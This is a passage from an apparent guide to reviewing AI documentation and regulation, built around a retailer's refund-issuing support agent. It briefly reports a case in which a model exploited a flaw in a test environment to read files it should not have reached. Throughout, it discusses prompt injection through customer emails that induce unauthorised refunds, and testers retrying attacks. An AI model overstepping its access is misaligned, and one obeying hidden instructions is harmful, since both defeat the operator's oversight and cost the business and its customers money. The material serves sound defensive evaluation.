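The failure rate in the sound sentence is 3%, the worst figure reported, while the rate in the unsupported sentence is less than 1%. A buyer who compared only the figures would therefore prefer the claim that has no evidence. The 3% figure comes from 600 emails, so the true rate for emails of this kind is probably between 2% and 5%.

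Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who sent 50 different emails would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1%, the chance would still be 39%. So a claim can pass the first three steps and still report a poor result. A reviewer who marks a claim as "sound" should also say whether the result is good enough, because people who read only the mark will assume it is.

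The same steps can be applied to Anthropic's statement about the prompt injection benchmark. The statement is present and names a test, but it ranks the model against Anthropic's earlier models, so the reviewer has to check the detailed results for a failure rate. Those results cover outside attempts to attack the model, then three settings: writing code, operating a computer and browsing the web. A support agent that reads emails and issues refunds differs from all three, so the retailer would still need to run its own test.

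### What the card leaves out about the system

The provider's card doesn't cover the retailer's own software, so the retailer has to look elsewhere for answers to some of its most important questions.

| Question about the support agent | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Does retrieval check the sender before fetching an order? | The prompt assembler's code, and an email from an unrelated account |
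| Does the 100-euro limit hold if the model asks for more? | Test requests sent straight to the tool runner |
| How long does the provider keep prompts? | The contract and the provider's retention policy |
| Which model wrote each reply? | The provider's change log, and the version recorded with each reply |
| Do the retailer's instructions weaken the model's safeguards? | The developer's tests, repeated with the retailer's own prompt |
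| Do supervisors read what they approve? | Approval records, and a few bad requests planted among the real ones |

The model a customer selects may not write every reply. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that safeguards would send queries on some topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic had tuned them cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. A retailer that sells garden chemicals might therefore have a second model answer some of its questions about weedkiller. It would then need to read both models' cards or ask whether it can switch the substitution off.

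The provider may also serve a compressed version of the model, which is cheaper to run but may not behave exactly like the version tested, so the retailer should ask about this too. The retailer should apply the same four steps to the claims in its own documentation of the support agent as to the provider's claims about the model. For example, the claim "A supervisor approves all large refunds" would fail the second step.

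### What audits of documentation have found

The largest audit, by Liang and colleagues, used a 2022 snapshot of Hugging Face and is now mostly of historical interest. About 43% of the site's 74,970 models had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Some sections appeared in far more of the cards than others.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
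| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Having a section didn't mean that a card gave useful information. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections contained results, so roughly 4% of all cards reported any. This is an estimate, because software sorted the sentences by topic. Among the top 100 models, about 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not meant for production. A disclaimer shifts responsibility to the buyer without explaining what goes wrong. Model-building tools apparently inserted about 85% of the environmental sections automatically.

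Time may not have been the main obstacle to writing model cards. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and the models' weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. However, 40 minutes is only enough to write up what someone already knows, and testing a model to fill in the missing evaluation section would take much longer.

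For large commercial developers, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into the company's main model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use. The average score was 40.69.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
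|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Index: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher, which could mean they are more open or just that they put more work into finding the answers. All 13 companies could respond to their initial scores, and these exchanges raised scores by 9.71 points on average. A gap of five or ten points between a company that took part and one that didn't is therefore weak evidence of a difference in openness.

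The average was 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI announced the new results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The size of the drop is misleading, because Wan and colleagues also changed the test. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. The set of companies changed too, and half as many submitted reports. There is still some evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

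The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is a journal version of the same paper and contains no new set of scores.

For the retailer, a few of the indicators are more useful than the total. Anthropic did better than OpenAI on nearly every indicator where the two differed, but OpenAI earned the point for its policy on keeping and deleting data and Anthropic didn't. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If the test questions were in the training data, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers, so even a precise benchmark score may not pass the third step.

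Some products have no card to review. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, looked for public cards for 14 popular image and video generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had none. Of the systems with cards, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections devoted to child safety.

### STREAM, a stricter standard for test results

The four steps leave the reviewer to decide how much evidence is enough. For one kind of claim, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in detail what a developer should report. Their standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies when writing it.

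| Part of the standard | Some of what the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The misuse in question, the score that would rule the danger in or out, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, the scoring method, and how well graders agree |
| Elicitation | The exact version, the safeguards switched on, and how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
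| Performance | Average or best scores, the number of runs, and the uncertainty |
| Baseline | How people did on the test, or why a comparison with people makes no sense |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, and any notable disagreement about it |

Elicitation matters because a low score can have several causes. The model may lack the ability, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or a safeguard may have blocked answers that an attacker could still get by other means. Without details of the elicitation, a reader can't tell whether the model is harmless or was badly tested.

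A reviewer using STREAM marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Partial credit requires every item on a minimum list, and full credit requires all or most of a longer one. The marks assess only the reporting, so a developer could score well by perfectly describing a poor test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the researchers judged the reporting separately before all three settled their differences, and they let the companies object to the results. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partially met, and the remaining seven were not met at all. No report included a sample question, the full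 details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would disprove its conclusions.

All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before it existed. The results are better read as a list of what was missing from the reports than as a judgment of the companies, especially since the reports were among the most detailed of their time.

One example shows how much a small omission can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. A reader would conclude that the new model was no more capable. But OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which made the test, required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI hadn't explained that the easier format might hide a difference between the models. This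 wasn't concealment, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only later.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model did better than the experts on three of six tests and about as well on the other three. This is much more alarming than a model being somewhat better than its last version. However, the virology comparison is unfair to the experts because they took a harder format of the test than the model did.

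Model cards still seem to omit what result would count as dangerous. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's card for the November models. In one exercise, teams used the model to work on a biological problem, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that Anthropic did not make clear what kind of higher number would have crossed it. Without that, readers can't tell whether 4 out of 10 would have changed the decision.

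The retailer can use the same questions even though it doesn't need to review weapons tests. McCaslin and colleagues think their standard would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, such as cybersecurity. Applying it to the sound sentence about refunds reveals gaps that the four steps missed. The developer hasn't explained who decided that a refund request was unauthorised, how many times the model saw each email, or what failure rate would have delayed the release. It also hasn't described how hard the testers tried. Sending 600 prepared emails is a weaker test than letting someone rewrite each failed email until it works, as a real thief would.

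### Whether fuller disclosure means a safer model

The Transparency Index measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its model is. It awards points for stating how much water the company used in training and how it organises its staff, and a company could earn points by publishing terrible test results. IBM's score of 95 means that it answered nearly all of the questions, which makes its model easier to assess but not necessarily harder to attack.

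A missing section doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. *Position* warns against drawing that conclusion about the image and video generators, since the researchers looked only at documents. A buyer that can't get an answer from the developer has to test the product or do without it.

Penalising a developer for what it discloses would be a mistake. In the September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It also reported that during an outside partner's test, the model had exploited a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have reached. These disclosures could make Anthropic's model look more dangerous than a rival's whose card mentioned no incidents, even if the rival had never checked for any. A fair comparison requires running the same test on both models.

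Reviewers still have good reasons to prefer the fuller card. Outsiders can correct a result only if they know how the developer obtained it, as with the virology test. A company that expects outsiders to check its work may also test more carefully, but neither the Index nor the STREAM audit measured this.

Detailed reports can also mislead. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A reviewer who only reads documents is unlikely to catch this kind of deception, so someone independent has to run the tests.

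Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were concerned that findings might expose trade secrets. The concern has some basis, since a thorough evaluation can reveal how a company builds or protects its models. But a company that controls the text can also remove an embarrassing result. When a model card cites an outside evaluator, the retailer should ask who had the final say over the published findings.

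Safety is another reason to withhold details, since a complete description of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave out such details, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Developers also worry that published test questions will end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing a single sample question, partly redacted if necessary, would help readers a lot while revealing little.

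Other excuses are weaker. Of the companies that declined to take part in the Transparency Index, one said its team was too busy, another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and a third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

A provider would find it hard to refuse the retailer's main question on any of these grounds, because it can state how often hidden emails led to unauthorised refunds without revealing the emails, the training method or anything useful to a weapon-maker. If the provider won't share the figure even in confidence, the retailer can measure the rate itself.

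## Documentation required by law and by buyers

A provider can refuse a customer's request for documents, but the law requires it to produce some. A reviewer needs to know who can demand each one, because many of the most detailed documents go only to regulators. No law discussed here specifically requires a provider to tell the retailer how often hidden emails lead to unauthorised refunds.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

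The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate documentation rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, or because it is part of a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device.

Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The retailer is therefore the provider of the support agent, and the outside company is the provider of the model.

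In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Many papers still give the original start date of August 2026. The official text is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, which has been in force since 27 July.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
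|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new units of an existing type and model. If a company buys an older system in 2028 and asks for its technical documentation, the seller may therefore be able to refuse lawfully.

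### What a high-risk system's documentation contains

The support agent isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list answering customers or issuing refunds. It could become high-risk if the retailer let it decide which customers could pay in instalments, because it would then be judging their creditworthiness. Looking for refund fraud would not make it high-risk, because the Act exempts the detection of financial fraud from the creditworthiness category.

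From December 2027, the retailer would have to write the technical documentation described in Annex IV before launching the instalment feature, keep it for ten years and show it to regulators on request. The three reviews would already have produced a good part of it.

| Annex IV requires | What the retailer has | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, version and connections to other software | The data flow diagram | Version history and instructions for use |
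| Architecture, design choices and third-party models | The diagram and a list of software libraries | Reasons for the main choices, and details from the model provider |
| Training and test data | The data classification | Where the data came from, and how the retailer selected and labelled it |
| Human oversight | The approval rule for large refunds | A way for staff to understand and overrule credit decisions |
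| Tests | Results for the refund limits | Accuracy and bias tests, with dated and signed reports |
| Cybersecurity | The threat list and fixes | Any new threats from the instalment feature |
| Risk management and monitoring | Threat ratings and a schedule of tests | Risks to customers' rights, and a monitoring plan |

The signature on a test report is useful to a reviewer, who then knows whom to ask about it.

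The Omnibus left Annex IV unchanged, but it lets small companies, and those slightly too large for that category, give the same information on a simplified form. The European Commission must write this form and, by 2 September 2027, publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

For credit decisions, the retailer would also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is to supply a questionnaire for this. The retailer could refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of answering the same questions twice.

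The retailer couldn't complete Annex IV alone, since it didn't train the model. The Act therefore requires it to agree in writing with the model provider on the information, technical access and other help it needs. The Omnibus lets regulators enforce this duty with fines.

If a company buys a finished AI system and turns it into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A reviewer should check the terms of use for this statement before planning any such change.

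### Self-assessment and outside assessment

For most systems under Annex III, the developer itself decides whether the system complies with the Act, a procedure called internal control. The developer checks its quality management, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the system goes into use, although a regulator can demand it later.

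The retailer could therefore approve its own instalment feature. It would be sensible to have someone who didn't build the feature approve it, though the Act doesn't require this.

Notified bodies, which are organisations designated by national authorities, carry out outside assessments. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can need one, and their developers may choose internal control instead if they have fully applied harmonised standards (official European technical standards) or the Commission's common specifications. Products under Annex I follow their own sector's assessment procedure, with the AI requirements added. The Omnibus confirms that putting high-risk AI in a product doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. The manufacturer can choose self-assessment if the sector's law allows it and the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications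 covering all the AI requirements.

A notified body has access to the training and test data, can ask for more evidence, and must run its own tests if the developer's tests don't satisfy it. If all of this is not enough, it can ask for access to the trained model. Its certificate is therefore much better evidence than a declaration signed only by the developer. The buyer still has to check which version and purpose the certificate covers.

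### What model developers must document

The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to far more models than the American state laws do. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. California's threshold is a thousand times higher.

Developers prepare one set of documents for regulators, under Annex XI, and another for companies that build on the model, under Annex XII.

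| Information | Regulators (Annex XI) | Companies building on the model (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use, release date and licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Types and formats of input and output | Yes | Yes, with maximum sizes |
| Sources and preparation of training data | Yes, in more detail | Yes, where applicable |
| Training method and main design choices | Yes | No |
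| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| Evaluation results and adversarial testing | Only for models with systemic risk | No |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Regulators can therefore see the results of test attacks on the largest models, but Annex XII gives the retailer no explicit right to see them.

The retailer can argue for more than Annex XII lists, because the annex is only a minimum and the Act also requires the documentation to give companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A tendency to obey instructions hidden in emails is clearly a limitation. The model provider could cite the Act's protection of trade secrets, but that is a weak reason for withholding a failure rate. The retailer's request should cite the requirement about capabilities and limitations,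 and if the provider refuses, the retailer can complain to the AI Office.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the two sets of information. Each item is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model, so a completed form isn't automatically public. Developers who sign this part of the code promise to publish contact details for requests and to give these companies any further information they need, within 14 days except in unusual circumstances.

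Signing the code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so the retailer should check whether its provider signed the transparency chapter. A developer can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but according to the Omnibus, codes of practice don't create a legal presumption of compliance. The claims in a completed form therefore need checking, like those in a model card.

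The public gets less information, but every developer covered by these rules must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of free, open-source models must publish this summary too, but they don't have to prepare the Annex XI and XII documents unless their model poses systemic risk. If the retailer ran an open-source model on its own servers, it might have nobody to ask for the missing information.

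These duties began on 2 August 2025, though models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it doesn't approve each model before release.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that gives their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions.

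A model card that includes these items satisfies the requirement. A developer could fit them all on half a page and leave out the metrics, evaluation data and training data that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. The list of languages is useful to the retailer, but a language can be listed as supported even if nobody tested the model's resistance to hidden instructions in it.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Refund fraud at one retailer is far less serious than that. These developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards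 for the disclosures.

Developers can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can. They must keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a model is covered, because developers don't have to publish the amount of computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and it has to consider this problem when it does.

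New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same seven items, thresholds and rule about model cards as California's law.

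New York's law differs from California's mainly in enforcement. Large developers must file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. A new state office in New York may add reporting requirements and will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, which buyers can check.

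New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban probably doesn't cover a false claim about prompt injection in customer emails.

Neither law applies to the retailer, because it hasn't trained a model of this size. Building on somebody else's model doesn't make it a frontier developer.

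### What American federal agencies ask for

A buyer can also demand documents as a condition of purchase. American federal agencies have to do this under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo also known as M-26-04. When an agency invites bids for a large language model, it must request four things:

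- the acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card, or some combination of these
- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

The memo is meant to check that models are truthful and ideologically neutral, and security is not one of its principles. It describes what model cards often contain, such as a training summary, known risks and benchmark scores, but sets no standard for them. A vendor could probably meet the minimum with a card that omits prompt injection.

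Agencies may ask for more, including the results of bias tests and the instructions built into the system. If the vendor didn't develop the model, agencies can also ask what the vendor has changed through fine-tuning, filters or its own instructions. A private buyer of a finished support agent should ask this too.

The memo acknowledges that resellers may know less than developers and advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive details, such as model weights, where possible. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them.

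Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the Office extends it. Private buyers could copy one of its better ideas and make the important disclosure requirements a condition of payment, so that a vendor that refuses to correct a failure can lose the contract.

### The rules compared

| Rules | Who must document | What | Who can read it | From | Does anyone check it? |
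|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The system's developer | Annex IV documentation | Regulators and notified bodies; users get instructions | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Usually the developer; notified bodies for some biometric systems and products |
| EU, general-purpose models | The model's developer | Annex XI and XII documentation; a training summary | Regulators get XI, companies building on the model get XII, and the public gets the summary | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 | The AI Office can, but not routinely |
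| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Transparency report; large developers add a framework and risk summaries | The public, except for redactions | 1 January 2026 | No routine audit; the attorney general can sue large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 operations | The same, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | The public can read the reports and a list of filers | 1 January 2027 | No routine audit; the attorney general can sue large developers |
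| US federal purchasing | Vendors of language models | Use policy, cards, user resources and a feedback channel | The agency | Bids invited after 11 December 2025 | The agency, largely from the vendor's own documents |

### What the retailer can obtain

The retailer can start with the public documents, which should include the training summary and, if the model is large enough to fall under the American state laws, a transparency report or model card. A large developer's safety framework is also public, but it covers catastrophic risks and will rarely help with questions about refunds.

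Next, the retailer can ask the model provider for the Annex XII documentation. The retailer qualifies because it is building its own AI system on the model. If it gets the model through a cloud company, it may have to ask both the developer, which knows how it trained the model, and the cloud company, which knows how it runs the service.

European data protection law is more useful than the AI Act for establishing how long the provider keeps prompts. If the provider handles customers' personal data on the retailer's behalf, their contract must cover how long this processing lasts and require the provider to delete or return the data when the service ends. The provider must also allow audits and supply the information needed to show that it complies. The retailer can use these rights to ask about copies in backups and safety logs as well as in the main system.

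The contract should also give the retailer three things that no law clearly guarantees: advance notice of changes to the model, the results of tests with hidden instructions, and permission to run such tests itself. A large retailer may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small one will probably have to accept the provider's standard contract, so it should compare different providers' contracts before choosing a model.

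The retailer won't be able to get the Annex XI documentation or the confidential reports that developers send to American states. A reviewer shouldn't mark a provider down for withholding them, but can ask whether it will share relevant parts under a confidentiality agreement.

The retailer has to document its own part of the system. The AI Act doesn't currently require technical documentation for a system like this, but it requires the retailer to design the agent so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator, confirms that the EU did not postpone this duty. The retailer should also write a short note explaining why the agent isn't high-risk and naming the changes that would require a new decision, such as the instalment feature. Otherwise, the team that adds the feature may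 not realise it has turned a customer-support tool into a regulated credit system.

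## Writing the questions and scoring the answers

The retailer now has data labels to enforce, threats to fix, claims in a model card to check and documents to request. Several people will share this work, and others will repeat it next year. A questionnaire can keep their reviews consistent, but only if two people who see the same evidence would give the same answers, which depends mostly on how the questions are worded.

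### Questions that two people answer alike

Each of these questions about the support agent has a common fault.

| Poor question | Fault | Replacement | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent well protected against prompt injection? | Vague, because people differ on what "well protected" means | Of 200 test emails with hidden instructions, how many made the current version request an unauthorised refund? | The emails, the outputs and the version number |
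| Does the system check who customers are and limit their refunds? | Double-barrelled, because it may do one and not the other | (a) Does retrieval refuse to fetch an order for an unverified sender? (b) Does the tool runner hold any refund that takes an order's total above 100 euros? | A test result for each |
| Do supervisors approve large refunds? | Anyone can say "yes" without looking | Of the last 20 refunds above 100 euros, how many have a supervisor's approval recorded before the payment? | The 20 records |

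The first and last replacement questions have numerical answers, so the questionnaire must also state which numbers are acceptable. Two reviewers may agree that six of the 200 emails succeeded but disagree about whether six is too many. The retailer should set the limit before the test, when nobody has a result to defend.

Asking whether a rule exists also differs from asking whether anyone follows it. *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Nour Eldin, Sellami and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "Is there a documented access control policy?" with "Are user access rights reviewed periodically?" A supplier could truthfully answer yes to the first and no to the second. The second question is still vague, because "periodically" could mean weekly or once a decade. The retailer would learn more by asking for the date someone last reviewed the list of people who can edit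 help articles.

Nour Eldin and colleagues also point out that companies' question libraries collect duplicates as they grow. Duplicates waste time and can distort a score. If three questions cover the access policy and one covers prompt injection, the policy counts three times as much.

Technical standards also contain poor questions. *Specification for the Open Checklist Interactive Language (OCIL) Version 2.0* (Waltermire, Scarfone and Casipe, 2011) defines a NIST format for questionnaires that software can process. One example question, taken from an audit tool, is whether an organisation has reduced the risk of theft, fraud or misuse by ensuring that recruits understand their responsibilities before they are hired. An organisation could brief every recruit without preventing any thefts, and the example treats "yes" as a pass without requiring proof.

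The format lets an author make evidence compulsory, so that a missing document produces an error instead of a pass. Waltermire and colleagues advise doing this only where necessary, because nobody can complete the questionnaire without the document. They also warn that copying sensitive evidence creates a security risk. The 20 refund records contain customers' names, so their folder needs the same label as the order records.

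### Why "unknown" and "not applicable" need separate answers

If a form offers only "yes" and "no", a person who doesn't know the answer has to guess. Adding a single box for "unknown or not applicable" isn't much better, because the two answers need different responses. Someone has to investigate an unknown, while a question that doesn't apply needs no work now but may become relevant if the system changes.

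Waltermire and colleagues use six results.

| Result | Example from the support agent |
|---|---|
| Pass | The tool runner held a 150-euro refund for approval |
| Fail | The tool runner paid it |
| Unknown | The provider hasn't explained how long it keeps prompts |
| Not applicable | The question concerns attachments, which the agent doesn't accept |
| Not tested | Nobody has sent the agent a hidden instruction |
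| Error | The form asks for a number and the answer is "several" |

When every item in a group has to pass, one failure fails the group. If nothing fails but any answer is unknown, untested or an error, the group still doesn't pass. "Not applicable" answers are ignored unless every answer is "not applicable".

People can use "not applicable" to avoid an awkward question, so the form should ask for a reason and for the change that would make the question apply. For a question about attachments, the reason might be "the mail server removes them", and the question would apply if the retailer started letting customers send photographs of damaged goods.

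The choice also affects the score. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, which covers security checklists, leaves inapplicable items out of the total. The US defence department's rules for suppliers count them as met, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Suppose a supplier passes 12 of 20 equally weighted questions, fails four and marks four as inapplicable. It scores 75% if the inapplicable questions are left out and 80% if they count as met. A buyer comparing two suppliers' scores should check that both used the same rule.

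### Fixed and branching questionnaires

A questionnaire can be fixed, with the same questions for everyone, or branching, with later questions that depend on earlier answers. In a branching questionnaire, for example, the owner of an AI system that can't issue refunds never sees the questions about refund limits.

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined branching and fixed questionnaires in online tools that claim to help companies work out what the AI Act requires of them. They found that branching suits the Act better, because many of its duties apply only under certain conditions. Fixed questionnaires are quicker to complete, but they apply the same narrow set of questions to very different systems and often produce generic advice.

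A single badly worded question can make a branching questionnaire give the wrong result. One of the tools immediately classified a system as prohibited if the user selected "real-time biometric identification". The Act's ban is narrower, and another tool asked more precisely about remote identification in public places for law enforcement. A company with a lawful system had to answer the first tool's question inaccurately to get past it.

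The same could happen at the retailer. Suppose one question is "Can the model issue refunds?" An engineer may correctly answer "no", because the model only produces text and the tool runner issues the refunds. The questionnaire then skips every question about refund limits, and the finished report doesn't show that anything is missing. It would be safer to ask, "Can any part of the system issue a refund without a person's approval?"

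For suppliers, a sensible compromise is a short set of questions that every supplier answers, followed by branches for particular features. The shared questions let the retailer compare suppliers. The report should also list each skipped question and the answer that caused the skip, so that a second reviewer can spot questions that were skipped by mistake.

### Averages and questions that must be passed

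Suppose the retailer's questionnaire has 20 questions of equal weight. The support agent gets full marks on 17 and zero on three, for an average of 85%. Two of the zeros are minor: one help article has no owner, and nobody has set a date for the next review. The third is because nobody has tested the agent for prompt injection. A manager who sees only "85%" has no reason to ask about prompt injection.

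| Scoring rule | Result for the same answers |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 85% |
| Average with prompt injection counted five times | 71% |
| Average that leaves out untested items | 89% |
| All 20 questions must pass | Fail |
| At least 80%, and four named questions must pass | Fail, because of prompt injection |

Extra weight lowers the score, but the agent would still pass if the threshold were 70%. Leaving out untested items raises the score, which rewards the retailer for not doing the test.

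One weakness of NIST's checklist format is that its scoring formulas leave out items that nobody checked, along with those that don't apply. The "absolute" score is 1 if every remaining item passes and 0 otherwise. One of NIST's sample results scores 67.5 under the default weighted average and 0 under the absolute rule, so the absolute score makes a failure more obvious. But a checklist with 17 passes and three unchecked items would still get an absolute score of 1.

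Some certificates depend on an average score. HITRUST (2024), which certifies organisations' security, offers an AI assessment with up to 44 requirements, whose average score must reach 62 or 83, depending on the type of assessment. With 44 requirements, a company could get full marks on 37 and zero on seven and still average 84, enough for either type. HITRUST has a separate procedure for identifying gaps and corrective actions, so low marks are not ignored. It also averages the AI requirements separately, so a company can't make up for an untested model with good physical security.

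The American defence rules combine a score with limits on what can remain unfinished. At the lowest level, suppliers must meet every requirement. At the next level, a supplier can pass conditionally with some requirements still open. Its score must be at least 80% of the number of requirements, and generally no open requirement may be worth more than one point, according to *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, CustomsMobile's reprint of the regulation.

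The retailer could use a similar rule, with four questions that the support agent must pass whatever its average.

- Does the tool runner enforce the refund limits when a tester bypasses the model?
- Does retrieval refuse to fetch an order for an unverified sender?
- Does the prompt assembler keep customers' addresses out of every prompt?
- Has someone tested the current version with hidden instructions, and did the result meet the limit set beforehand?

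The last question has two parts, which does no harm here because both have to be true. For all four questions, "unknown" and "not tested" count as failures.

If all 20 answers had to pass, a missing review date would block the launch just as an untested attack would, although the scoring would be simpler. Managers would soon grant exceptions, and might grant one for prompt injection too. The retailer should choose the must-pass questions before anyone answers them, or it may be tempted to drop whichever one failed.

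There will still be occasional exceptions. NIST's format has a useful record for them, which contains the old result, the new result, the reason, the time and the name of the person who authorised the change.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

To check whether the questions are clear, the retailer can ask two people to answer them separately using the same evidence. For example, reviewers A and B could each judge the same 50 controls, which are safeguards such as the refund limit.

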